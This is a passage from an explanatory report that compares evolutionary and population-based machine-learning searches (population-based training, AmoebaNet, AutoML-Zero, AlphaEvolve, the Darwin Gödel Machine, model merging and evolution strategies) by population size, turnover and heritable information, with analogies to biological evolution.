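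The method also puts short-term gains ahead of final performance, even with a larger population. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a network's score at once, but keeping it high for longer often produces a better network in the end. Selection on current scores therefore favours networks whose learning rate drops too soon. Dalibard and Jaderberg showed this with 50 networks on ImageNet, comparing them every 2,400 steps. Networks trained on the schedules the method found reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand.

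To fix this, they changed the fitness measure. They split the population into groups and judged some groups by how quickly a network improved after receiving settings from another group. With 22 networks, the new version found schedules that reached 76.0%, a gain of more than 4 percentage points from changing the measure. More than doubling the population, to 50 networks, raised the result only to 76.5%.

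According to *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025), frequent selection makes the population too uniform and lowers settings such as the learning rate too early. Longer intervals between rounds allow a fairer comparison but leave fewer chances to adapt, and at very long intervals the method resembles random search. This limits the number of useful rounds in a training run of fixed length.

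### Robots and simulated worlds in 2025 and 2026

Population-based training is now an ordinary tool in robotics. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a framework for training robots in simulation, includes it because some training runs stall while others with the same goal progress quickly. *ADEPT* (2026) used it to train a robot hand to turn objects to a target position, with 16 control programs running in parallel. The bottom 40% were eligible for replacement, but any of them that performed nearly as well as the best program kept its weights and only had its settings mutated.

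Training in *ADEPT* rewards partial progress, while the outer loop ranks the programs by how often they succeed. *ADEPT* thus uses the split between internal reward and fitness that the 2017 method allowed, although its programmers wrote both measures themselves.

*Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) applied the method to artificial ecosystems, in which small neural networks compete for territory on a grid. It trained 30 worlds for 500 iterations and replaced a quarter of them every 5 iterations. Over 100 rounds, this was equivalent to replacing the whole population about 25 times. The run took about 3,000 evaluations, fewer than the translation experiment nine years earlier.

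### Language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method has had little use in the later stages of language-model training. The two main examples, both from 2026, use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. They also use LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a large model whose own weights stay fixed. An adapter is easy to copy because it takes up tens of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for the model.

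*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway et al., 2026) trained four "teacher" adapters and four "student" adapters on one model with 7 billion weights. Teachers invent programming problems and students try to solve them. A teacher earns more reward the more often its student fails, but nothing if the student never succeeds. Fitness is a rating based on these contests, so it depends on the opponents an adapter has faced, much as a predator's success depends on its prey.

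Training lasted 200 steps. Every 10 steps, offspring of higher-rated adapters replaced the lowest-rated quarter of each group (one teacher and one student). This gave about 20 rounds of replacement, enough to replace each group five times, and about 800 contests. The 2017 method copied weights exactly and mutated the settings, whereas *PopuLoRA* trains every adapter with the same settings and alters the inherited weights, either by adding noise to one parent's weights or by combining the weights of two parents. Offspring needed 10 to 20 training steps to match their parents, so some could face the next round before they had caught up.

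The eight adapters solved an average of 27.0% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, compared with 17.3% for a single adapter that set its own problems. Selection may explain little of this improvement, because one teacher and one student, with no rivals to select from, also beat the single adapter on most tests. Castanyer and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to separating the two roles, and say that new behaviour still comes from gradient training.

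Sharing one model also weakens the argument that large populations take too much compute to train. Training eight adapters took 80 hours on a machine with eight processors, compared with 61 hours for one adapter, and training sixteen would take an estimated 110 hours. Memory and communication between processors still limit how many adapters one machine can train.

Xu and colleagues stayed closer to the 2017 method. They trained eight copies of a model with 4 billion weights on logic puzzles for 66 hours, using four processors per copy. The outer loop could change 55 settings, including 35 that control how often each type of puzzle appears in training. It scored each copy about every 0.4 hours, or roughly 165 times per copy and 1,300 times in total. Most evaluations changed nothing, because only a copy in the bottom quarter could change, and it received another copy's weights only if it was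 far behind the leader. Over the whole run, the program made 82 such replacements, or about ten turnovers of the population.

The benefit depended on the starting settings. With well-tuned settings, eight separate runs averaged 75.4% on the test puzzles and the population averaged 77.6%. With poor settings, the separate runs fell to 40.9%, while the population reached 76.4%. Copying without mutation reached 70.1%, so most of the improvement came from replacing failing models with copies of better ones. In another experiment, on a mix of tasks including mathematics and programming, Xu and colleagues used the population's final settings to train new models from the start. These models did better than models trained with the original settings but never matched the population, which suggests that the inherited weights also contributed.

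Xu and colleagues also doubled the puzzle population to 16. The best test score rose from 79.4% to 81.0%, but each figure is the highest result any member achieved. A larger population has more chances to get a high score by luck, and a score near 80% on 998 puzzles has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the true gain could be close to zero.

### Very large populations in theory

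The largest recent population is in a mathematical study, *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026), which trained 500 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and evolved three settings over 30 rounds. Training 500 networks is practical because each has only about 4,600 weights. The table compares this run with the others, using totals calculated from the published settings.

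| Run | Members | Rounds | Turnovers | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Jaderberg and colleagues | 32 | 200 | not fixed | 6,400 |
| Image generation, Jaderberg and colleagues | 45 | 200 | 40 | 9,000 |
| Atari, Jaderberg and colleagues | 80 | 25–250 | 5–50 | 2,000–20,000 |
| Grid worlds, *Evolving Many Worlds* | 30 | 100 | 25 | 3,000 |
| Programming, Castanyer and colleagues | 4 teachers, 4 students | 20 | 5 | 800 contests |
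| Logic puzzles, Xu and colleagues | 8 | about 165 | 10 | 1,300 |
| Pole balancing, Borghi and colleagues | 500 | 30 | 6 | 15,000 |

Borghi and colleagues also worked out what happens as the population grows without limit. They replace the individual networks with a density f, the share of the population that has weights θ and hyperparameters h at time t. It changes according to

∂f/∂t = T[f] + E[f],

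where T is the effect of training on the weights and E is the effect of copying fitter networks and mutating their settings. In tests on simple functions with two weights and two settings, populations of 1,000 to 100,000 behaved more predictably as they grew.

A simpler equation follows if training is much faster than selection. The weights then settle into a stable spread before the next round, and that spread depends only on the settings. Each setting h therefore has an average fitness, F(h). If each round also makes only a small change, the density ρ of settings follows

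∂ρ/∂t = ρ(F(h) − F̄) + (σ²/2)Δρ,

where F̄ is the average fitness of the population and σ is the size of mutations. The first term makes settings with above-average fitness more common, and the second spreads the settings out through mutation. Biologists use the same equation for evolving populations. Without assuming small changes, Borghi and colleagues proved that the population's average setting gets close to the best one exponentially fast, provided that there is a single best setting, selection is strong enough and fitness meets some technical conditions.

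If training settled completely between rounds, inheriting weights would make no difference, because a network's final weights would follow the same distribution wherever it started. In the experiments on DeepMind Lab and with language models, inherited weights mattered a great deal. The simpler equation therefore describes how settings evolve but omits the inherited learning behind much of the method's practical success.

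## Evolution of network architectures and programs

Population-based training tunes the settings that control a network's training but does not change the network's design. Other evolutionary methods vary the network's layers and the connections between them, or the program that makes a model learn. The scale of these searches depends mainly on how much computation each candidate requires. Searches over image classifiers that take hours to train have covered thousands of candidates, while a search over very small programs covered perhaps ten trillion.

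### A thousand image classifiers

Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, evolved networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The run began with 1,000 copies of one very simple network that had no hidden layers. Then 250 computers, called workers, repeated the following cycle without waiting for one another:

1. The worker picks two networks at random and compares their accuracy on photographs that neither has trained on.
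2. It deletes the less accurate one.
3. It copies the other and makes a random change, such as adding a layer, adding a connection that skips over layers, or altering the learning rate.
4. It trains the child for 25,600 steps, measures its accuracy and adds it to the population.

"Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers" (2017) used an evolutionary algorithm to design neural networks that classify images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The best network from five runs reached 94.6% accuracy, and the average across the runs was 94.1%. Each run took about 9×10¹⁹ FLOP. Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation involved in the evolution of nervous systems, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is about 10²¹ times the computation in one run.

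A child kept its parent's weights in every layer that still had the same shape, so this method is partly Lamarckian. A large network needs more than 25,600 steps of training, so the best networks relied on training their ancestors had received. Accuracy fell to 92.2% when Real and colleagues turned off weight inheritance, and to 87.3% when they kept it but chose at random which networks reproduced and died. Selection therefore contributed more than inherited training, at least in a run of this length.

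The paper does not report how many networks were trained or how long the winner's line of descent was. *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (Real, 2018) includes a plot of one run that shows thousands of networks. Each contest removes one network and adds one, so the population of 1,000 turns over once every 1,000 births, and a few thousand networks would be only a few turnovers. If accuracy were unrelated to ancestry, each turnover would lengthen the average line of descent by one step. The winner's line was probably longer than average because a deep network needed many parts and mutations added them one at a time.

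Larger populations reached higher accuracy in the same running time, and populations of two could get stuck at very low accuracy. This can happen when every single change to a network makes it worse but some pair of changes would make it better. In a population of two, the network wins its contest and produces a child with one change. The child is worse, so it loses the next contest and is removed before it can produce a child with the second change. In a population of 1,000, the worse child may go hundreds of contests before the program draws it, and it may then meet an even weaker opponent, win, and have a child of its own. The *E. coli* in the flasks face a similar obstacle when the first of two mutations is useless alone.

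Real and colleagues freed stuck populations by temporarily raising the mutation rate or by resetting every network's weights. Both methods worked well but required a lot of computation.

### AmoebaNet

The same group's next search, described in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018), produced a family of networks named AmoebaNet. It used a population of only 100 networks. To produce each child, the program drew 25 networks at random and made the most accurate one the parent. It copied the parent's architecture with one feature changed, trained the child from scratch, and removed the oldest network in the population, however accurate it was. This combination of population size and sample size did best of the five the researchers tried.

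Picking the best of 25 networks selects much more strongly than picking the better of two. With 25, the ten best networks supply about 93% of the parents, and the worst half almost never reproduce.

Removing the oldest network reduces the effect of chance on the search. Two networks with the same architecture can reach different accuracies because training is partly random. If the search removed only inaccurate networks, one that scored well by chance could stay for the whole run and fill the population with its descendants. When every network is soon removed, an architecture can persist only if its copies repeatedly train well. The children inherit an architecture but no trained weights, so AmoebaNet is a Baldwinian method.

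One run trained 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors in about seven days. The first 100 networks formed the initial population, and the other 19,900 were births, enough to replace the population about 200 times. Each network stayed in the population for 100 births. If parents were on average halfway through that span when they reproduced, a generation took 50 births, and a typical lineage had about 400 generations.

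That calculation assumes that each child joins the population before the program picks the next parent, but the actual run trained 450 children at once. Seven days on 450 processors is 75,600 processor-hours, or about 3.8 hours per network, so a week allowed only about 44 successive rounds of training. Networks also spent time in the population before reproducing, so a typical lineage had about 40 generations. This is far fewer than the run's 200 population turnovers because most of the networks were trained in parallel.

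Networks that trained quickly could go through more generations in the week. Real and colleagues suspect that this is why the evolved networks needed less computation than those found by reinforcement learning in the same search space. If they are right, the evolutionary search also selected for speed, even though networks were scored only on accuracy.

Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar final accuracy, and both beat random search. The researchers then enlarged the best architecture and trained it on ImageNet, where it reached 83.9% accuracy, a record at the time.

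### How much an architecture can hold

The heritable description in AmoebaNet is short enough to measure. Each network is a stack of repeated modules called cells, of two kinds: one preserves the size of the image and the other shrinks it. Evolution designs one cell of each kind. A cell contains five combinations. Each combination takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outcomes. The first combination can draw on the cell's two inputs, the second can also use the result of the first, and so on up to six choices for the fifth. The number of possible descriptions of one cell is therefore

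(2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)² × 8¹⁰ ≈ 5.6×10¹⁴.

Two cells give the square of this, about 3×10²⁹. Its base-2 logarithm is 98, so the description holds at most 98 bits, about the same as 12 characters of plain text.

The usable amount of information is smaller because some descriptions specify the same cell in different ways. *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (2017) also counts 5.6×10¹⁴ descriptions of one cell but estimates that about 10¹² are distinct, which leaves about 80 bits for two cells. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives a higher figure of 10³⁵ architectures for the whole space, or 116 bits.

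The human genome has 3 billion letters at two bits each, a raw capacity of about 6×10⁹ bits, or some 60 million times AmoebaNet's 98 bits. Many letters can change without affecting the body, so the raw figure overstates the information selection can act on. Even if only one letter in a hundred mattered, the genome would still hold about 600,000 times as much as AmoebaNet's description. Real and colleagues also ran small searches with 15 combinations per cell and 19 operations; their descriptions held about 430 bits by the same count.

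Because the description is so short, a small population can try most of the architectures similar to its current one. An AmoebaNet architecture has about 200 variants that differ from it by a single change of input or operation. Two turnovers of the population produce 200 births, so a population that had settled on one architecture would soon have tried most of these variants. A flask of *E. coli*, even with hundreds of millions of cells, needs about 400 generations to produce as many mutations as there are possible single-letter changes to the genome.

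Before the search began, experts had also filled the space with good designs by choosing the operations, the way the cells stack, and the training procedure. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* reports that accuracy varies rather little between designs in a similar space of about 10¹⁸ architectures. This kind of description specifies a network's wiring but not what the network learns to pursue. Every candidate was trained to reduce the same loss, which the programmers had written, so selection could not have changed the candidates' internal reward.

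The inherited weights in the 2017 search are a much longer description. The best network had 5.4 million weights, or about 170 million bits at 32 bits per weight. But gradient descent set nearly all of those bits. Mutations changed structure and settings, and selection determined which lines of training continued. The capacity of a description is therefore only an upper limit on how much information the outer loop of mutation and selection can itself add to it.

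### Evolving the learning program

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved the learning algorithm itself. Each candidate was a short program with one part that set up the memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from the right answers. The programs started out empty, and mutations inserted, removed or altered instructions from a list of basic mathematical operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Fitness was the program's accuracy on small image tasks after its learning part had run. The memory was blank at the start of each evaluation, so offspring inherited their parents' code but nothing their parents had learned.

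These candidates took little compute to evaluate. The largest experiments ran 10,000 processes for five days, each with its own population of 100 programs, so one million programs existed at once. The processes occasionally exchanged programs. The paper reports speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. It gives no total, but if those speeds held throughout, one experiment tried between 9×10¹² and 4×10¹³ programs. The total may be much lower, since the harder tasks must have run more slowly. The estimate also includes programs that the system stopped early and programs that received a stored score because they behaved exactly like an earlier one.

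Even so, 10¹³ candidates would be about a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived and within a factor of ten of the number of cells in the *E. coli* experiment. Each process would have replaced its whole population about 10⁷ times. Here, too, each new program replaced the oldest, but each process finished one program before starting the next, so a line of descent would have had about 2×10⁷ steps, compared with at most 350,000 generations in the human line since it split from chimpanzees. A machine search can therefore match or exceed some biological counts if each candidate's life is short and simple enough.

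The search had to be large because good programs were rare. Random search found only one acceptable program in 10⁷ for a simple straight-line fitting problem, and the rate for other easy tasks could be as low as one in 10¹². Scale made a clear difference in a simplified version of the main experiment, where the target was to beat a plain neural network:

| Processes | Programs alive at once | Runs that beat the plain network |
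|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 53% |

In the full experiments, 13 of 20 runs produced a program that did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of image classes. The best program scored 84.1% on full-size images after the researchers tuned its constants, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network. It used several techniques that human researchers already knew, including averaging the weights over training.

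One test showed that evolution favours built-in knowledge in a stable environment and the ability to learn in a varied one. The search had to find a program that reproduced the answers of a "teacher" network. With a single teacher, the winning program contained the teacher's weights. With many tasks, such as 100, each based on different weights, no fixed set of numbers could succeed, and the search produced a program that learned the weights by gradient descent.

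Some of the evolved programs also relied on coincidences. One set its learning rate equal to the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value for the small images used in the search. On larger images the vector's length changed, which made the learning rate unsuitable, and accuracy could drop dramatically. The researchers had to find such formulas by hand and replace them with tunable constants. The human taste for sugar also works badly outside the conditions in which it evolved, but the program's failure was in part of a learning method, and the program had no goal that could differ from its fitness.

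### Language models as the source of variation

All the mutations described so far were random. In many recent searches, a language model reads existing programs and proposes changes to them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early example, *Evolution through Large Models*, which used models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators".

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. The system draws a parent and several other programs from a database and gives them to a language model with their scores. The model writes an edit to the parent, and the system runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for this case in 56 years. On more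 than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%.

One of its worked examples is an image classifier. In a single step, the language model doubles the network's main blocks from three to six and switches to a different training algorithm with a penalty on large weights. The stated reasons are that a larger network can learn more complex features and that the penalty should help it cope with unseen data. In the 2017 search, changes like these would have taken a series of separate mutations, each of which had to survive its own contests.

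Real argued in 2018 that mutations should be simple. If a single mutation could turn a seed network into a famous expert design, the experimenter would have built that design into the mutation, and the search would not deserve credit for finding it. AlphaEvolve's mutations are proposed by language models, whose training data includes descriptions of the famous designs. This makes AlphaEvolve a better tool, but its results are weaker evidence of what selection can do.

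Novikov and colleagues say that their system needs only thousands of samples from its language model, whereas FunSearch, the group's earlier system, used millions. Because the newer system tests so few candidates, it can use about 100 hours of computing time to evaluate each one.

In *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which examines the AlphaEvolve procedure, "population size" means the largest number of programs that the database can hold. When the database is full, the system ranks the programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some of them. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) gives figures for a version of AlphaEvolve that evolves programs for shortening text. The system began with 42 programs, divided equally among six separate populations called "islands". Each island had 48 slots for programs of different complexity and degree of compression, and each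 slot kept only its best program, so at most 288 programs could exist at once. A new program competed only with the one already in its slot, so a mediocre program could survive indefinitely if no better one arrived for that slot.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved a population of coding agents that write the changes to their own code, whereas AlphaEvolve uses a language model outside the population. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and tells it how to work. A parent examines the record of its own performance on a set of programming problems, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. Better agents are more likely to become parents, but an agent's chances fall with each working child it already has.

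The run started with one agent and produced one new agent in each of 80 iterations. The system kept every child that ran and could still edit code, so the archive could never exceed 81 agents. It never removed an agent to make room for another, so the idea of turnover doesn't apply. The main experiment ran two iterations in parallel, so the longest possible line of descent was about 40 steps. Over the run, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repositories, rose from 20% to 50%.

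Two comparisons indicate that the gain depended on both self-modification and the archive of earlier agents. The full system did better than a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications, so that improvements in an agent's code could not help it write better offspring. It also did better than a version that made each new agent from the most recent one, with no archive to choose parents from. The choice of parents therefore mattered even with only 80 births.

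A child inherited tools and working procedures, but the language model's weights never changed, so any goals that came from its training were the same in every agent. The process that chose parents was also fixed. Later systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, from 2026, in which the agents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This measure is closer to biological fitness than an agent's own test score is, because it includes how well the agent's descendants perform.

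### Comparing searches by count

The published figures, and the totals that follow from them, vary enormously:

| Search | Population | Candidates | Turnovers | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2017 | 1,000 | thousands shown for one run | perhaps a few | random |
| AmoebaNet | 100 | 20,000 | 200 | random |
| AutoML-Zero, largest runs | 10,000 groups of 100 | up to about 10¹³ | up to about 10⁷ | random |
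| FunSearch | not given here | millions | not given here | language model |
| AlphaEvolve | not given here | thousands | not given here | language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 1, growing to at most 81 | 80 | none | the parent agent |

Candidate programs from a language model draw on knowledge that random mutants lack. AutoML-Zero arrived at a short program for gradient descent through vast numbers of random changes. A language model can write such a program at the first attempt because its training text contains many versions of it. Its candidates therefore exclude most of the bad changes that selection would otherwise have to remove. Comparing methods by the number of candidates leaves out this knowledge and the computation used to train the model.

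Counting evaluations can also understate the number of trials, because a candidate program may run trials of its own. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, mostly to evolve programs that search for solutions instead of evolving the solutions directly. Each program searched for a fixed time and might have tried a very large number of possibilities, but its whole run counted as one evaluation in the outer loop.

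The number of evaluations can understate the work done in a search when agents run experiments between evaluations. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) put a language-model agent in charge of each island and let it test a program before submitting it for a score. The agents matched the final quality of other systems after far fewer evaluations but at a comparable cost, because much of the work had moved from the outer loop to the agents.

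Animals also do much of their trial and error within one life, so hidden trials alone do not make these systems unlike evolution. Informed mutation does make them unlike it, because mutations in nature are not based on an analysis of the parent's failures. This complicates any test of the claim about evolved goals. If an agent from one of these searches pursued something other than its score, the tendency might have come from the language model that wrote the agent's code or runs inside it, rather than from selection.

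## Evolved merging and evolution strategies for language models

Researchers also run evolutionary searches on the weights of language models. Some look for the best way to combine models that other people have trained, with as few as nine candidates in a round. Others make small random changes to every weight of a single model, and one experiment used more than a million altered copies at each step. That is about 50 times the upper estimate of the effective size of the human population, but the copies are much less like organisms than one might assume from their number.

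### Combining trained models

Model merging makes a new model out of existing ones without any further training. The simplest method averages the weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models with the same architecture, the merged model has weights

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets each model's share. This generally works only if both models descend from the same base model. Another method starts from the base model's weights, θ₀, and adds a multiple of what each descendant learned:

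θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀).

The changes can interfere with each other, for example when training raised a weight in one model and lowered it in the other. TIES-Merging keeps only the largest changes, determines whether they mostly raise or mostly lower each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, multiplying them by 10 if it drops 90%.

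Merging models this way requires choosing the multiples and the share of changes to drop. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) note in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* that many people consider this a "black art", and they used an evolutionary search to make the choices. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Their three source models each had 7 billion weights and were derived from the same base, Mistral-7B. One was good at Japanese and the other two were good at mathematics in English. The test had 250 problems, and an answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The Japanese model scored 9.6% and the mathematics models 18.4% and 30.0%.

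The recipe had two settings for each source model: how strongly to add its changes, and what share of them to keep. To find the six numbers, Akiba and colleagues used CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy. It repeats three steps:

1. It draws several recipes at random from a cloud around a central recipe.
2. It builds a merged model from each recipe and scores it.
3. It moves the centre towards the better recipes and reshapes the cloud, so that the next draws favour directions that have led to improvement.

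The usual population is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ recipes per generation, where n is the number of settings and the brackets mean rounding down. For six settings, 3 ln 6 is about 5.4, so the population is 9. The search ran for 1,000 trials, or about 111 generations. In each trial, a merged model answered 1,069 questions that were not in the test, for a total of about 1.07 million answers.

The best recipe scored 52.0% on the test, 22 points more than the best source model. Merging the same three models by the same method, but with settings from a popular guide, produced a score of 35.2%. The search therefore accounts for about 17 of the 22 points, and merging for the other 5. With 250 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain a gain of this size. After training on the same 1,069 questions, the best of the source models scored only 43.2%.

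The winning recipe added the three models' changes at similar strengths that summed to nearly 2, whereas in an ordinary average they would sum to 1. People still had to choose suitable models to merge. In a separate test, adding eight irrelevant models to the pool lowered the score from 50.0% to 40.8%.

The heritable description in this search is six numbers, which take 192 bits to store at 32 bits each, about twice as many as an AmoebaNet architecture. Gradient descent had set all the weights in the source models before the search began. Akiba and colleagues also tried longer recipes, with separate settings for different groups of layers, but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to the limited number of questions.

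### Stacking layers

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. Akiba and colleagues also made new models by stacking layers from two existing ones without changing the layers' weights. The two models had 64 layers in total. If a new model had 60 positions, and each could hold any layer or none, there would be about 10¹⁰⁹ possible stacks.

To reduce this number, they listed the 64 layers in order, repeated the list three times, and let the search switch each of the 192 entries on or off. That leaves 2¹⁹², or about 6×10⁵⁷, possible stacks. The search also adjusted the strength of the signal passing from one layer to the next, because a layer may work badly when its input comes from a layer that did not originally precede it. Removing these adjustments from a finished model lowered its performance by more than 20%.

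This search evaluated 128 candidates in each of 100 generations, for a total of 12,800 evaluations on batches of 200 questions. The best stack scored 36.4%, compared with 30.0% for the better of its two source models. The gain is small given that the search used nearly 13 times as many evaluations as the search over mixing weights. Part of it may also be luck, because the researchers tried every pairing of source models and reported the best. Stacking layers from the 52.0% merged model and the Japanese model raised the score to 55.2%, but the increase is about the size of the standard error.

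### Merged models that compete

In CMA-ES, a merged model never becomes a parent, because each round builds its candidates from the original source models. Only the centre and shape of the search distribution carry over to the next round. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) instead kept the merged models in an archive and merged them again.

Abrantes and colleagues began with two models of 7 billion weights, one good at mathematics and the other at tasks such as shopping on a website. Their program kept an archive of 15 models. To make a child, it picked two parents, a mixing ratio and a random point in the list of weights. It mixed the weights before that point in the chosen ratio and those after it in the opposite ratio. The child entered the archive only if it was fitter than the worst member. They did not use random mutation because, they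 say, it does not work well on large models.

Merging benefits from parents with different strengths, so the method protects variety. Each question is worth a fixed amount of fitness, split among the models that answer it correctly. Each model gets a fifteenth of that amount if all 15 are right, but a model that is the only one to answer correctly gets all of it. A model with a rare skill can therefore survive with a fairly low total score. The program also favours a second parent that does well on questions the first gets wrong.

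The run had a budget of 1,000 evaluations, enough to replace the whole archive of 15 at most 67 times. The real number was lower because many children can fail to enter the archive. The best model averaged 63.5% on the two tests, against 47.6% for the better source model. CMA-ES, with the same budget and 32 mixing settings, reached 49.1%. A plain genetic algorithm with the same archive size reached 60.1%, but its whole archive soon collapsed onto one solution. Small populations in population-based training have the same weakness.

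The winning model still scored below the specialist in both areas. It scored 86.8% on shopping, close to the specialist's 88.9%, but only 40.2% on mathematics, where the specialist scored 74.2%.

Abrantes and colleagues also evolved small networks that recognise handwritten digits. These networks had 19,210 weights and started from random values, so mutation and merging had to find every weight without gradient descent. An archive of 20 networks did about as well as CMA-ES applied directly to the weights, with less computation. Smaller archives improved faster at first but settled on worse solutions.

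In another experiment, the researchers merged image generators and scored them only on Japanese captions, yet the merged model still understood English. This ability must have come from the source models, since selection had not rewarded it. Similarly, if a merged model pursued a goal that its fitness score did not reward, the goal might be left over from the source models' training.

### Families of models as biological populations

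Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies population genetics to families of models. Developers often train new models on text that earlier models wrote. If a child learns from a limited sample of its parent's output, rare knowledge can be missing from the sample by chance, much as genetic drift removes rare genes. Suppose each child learns from n samples, and measure diversity, H, as the chance that two random draws from a model differ. After t generations of copying, the expected diversity is

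Hₜ = H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ.

With 200 samples per generation, the formula predicts that diversity halves in about 138 generations. The number of samples corresponds to population size, so the "individuals" are training examples, not models. Real networks copy imperfectly, and in Gilestro's tests some lost diversity more slowly than predicted and others faster.

Adding real data to each generation works like immigration into a population. If m real examples join a much larger number of copied ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the level in the real data. One real example per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%, however many copied examples there are. This formula describes overall diversity, but retaining a fact that appears in one real example in ten thousand takes about ten thousand real examples per generation.

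Gilestro compares merging to sexual reproduction because it can combine skills that arose in different lines of descent. Merges of three specialist models with 7 billion weights averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 81% for the best specialist. But averaging dilutes what each parent learned. If only one of ten parents has a useful change to its weights, a simple average keeps a tenth of that change. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to Darwin in 1867, when many people thought that offspring blended their parents' traits. Genes avoid this dilution because offspring inherit each parental gene copy either whole or not at all.

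Gilestro also followed three lines of language models for six generations. In each generation, every line trained a small adapter on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 examples of old ones, then passed the trained adapter to its child. By the end, lines that never merged averaged 79.6% across the six skills. Lines that had to merge with another line every generation fell to 27%. Lines that could refuse a harmful merge reached 79.2%, so merging brought no lasting benefit.

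Other experiments suggested that merges fail mainly because the parents have conflicting habits, for example when one has learned to answer "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". But these conflicts did not explain when the collapse began, since it came after several generations even in lines where the conflicting skills had not yet been introduced.

At first there was no selection among these lines, because every line continued whatever its score. Gilestro then added selection by replacing the worst line with a copy of the best after each generation. The lines that never merged then finished at 80.4%, less than one point higher than without selection. There were only three lines to select from, and there was little room for improvement, because a single model taught all six skills also reached only about 80%.

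In a separate simulation, 60 simple agents evolved for 80 generations. When fitness depended on agreement with the other agents rather than on the truth, the population settled on a wrong answer. Gilestro acknowledges that this result follows from the scoring rule, but it illustrates how much the outcome in a population of models depends on whoever writes the fitness measure.

### Three million models on Hugging Face

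No one manages the evolution of the largest collection of related models, which is on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The site had passed three million models by 2026, according to Gilestro. Most are altered versions or merges of a few foundation models, or were trained on another model's output. Users choose which models to copy, and some merged models have topped public leaderboards.

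Akiba and colleagues merged a Japanese model descended from Mistral-7B with two of its relatives. Developers had trained Mistral-7B further on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Japanese text, and others had then fine-tuned the result. The merged model is therefore three steps from Mistral-7B along this line of descent, and the first two steps involved a lot of gradient descent.

Three million is a count of everything on the site, so it cannot be compared with the population sizes in the experiments. An unpopular model can stay there indefinitely, because models do not compete for a fixed number of places. The models also have no common measure of fitness, since one person may want a good translator and another a model that fits on a laptop. The effective population size is probably far below three million, because most of the models descend from a few foundation models, as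 in a herd with only a few fathers.

### Changing every weight

An evolution strategy can treat every weight in a network as a setting to adjust. CMA-ES is too expensive for this, because its cost rises with the cube of the number of settings. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler method that keeps the cloud round and its size fixed. At each step, the program makes n copies of a central network with weights θ and adds different random noise, σεᵢ, to each copy, where σ sets the size of the noise. It measures each copy's fitness, Fᵢ, and updates the central network:

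θ′ = θ + (α/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ.

The higher a copy scores, the more its noise influences the new centre. The program then throws all the copies away. If every computer has the random numbers that the others used, each needs to send them only its scores, so the work is easy to divide among many machines.

Later papers disagree about how many copies Salimans and colleagues used. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440, while *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives 10,000. The original paper supports the lower figure. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 processor cores to train a simulated humanoid to walk. In their algorithm, each worker scores one copy before every update, which makes 1,440 copies. They also scored copies in pairs with opposite noise, so the number would be 2,880 if each core handled a whole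 pair. Their description of the method and experiments does not mention a population of 10,000.

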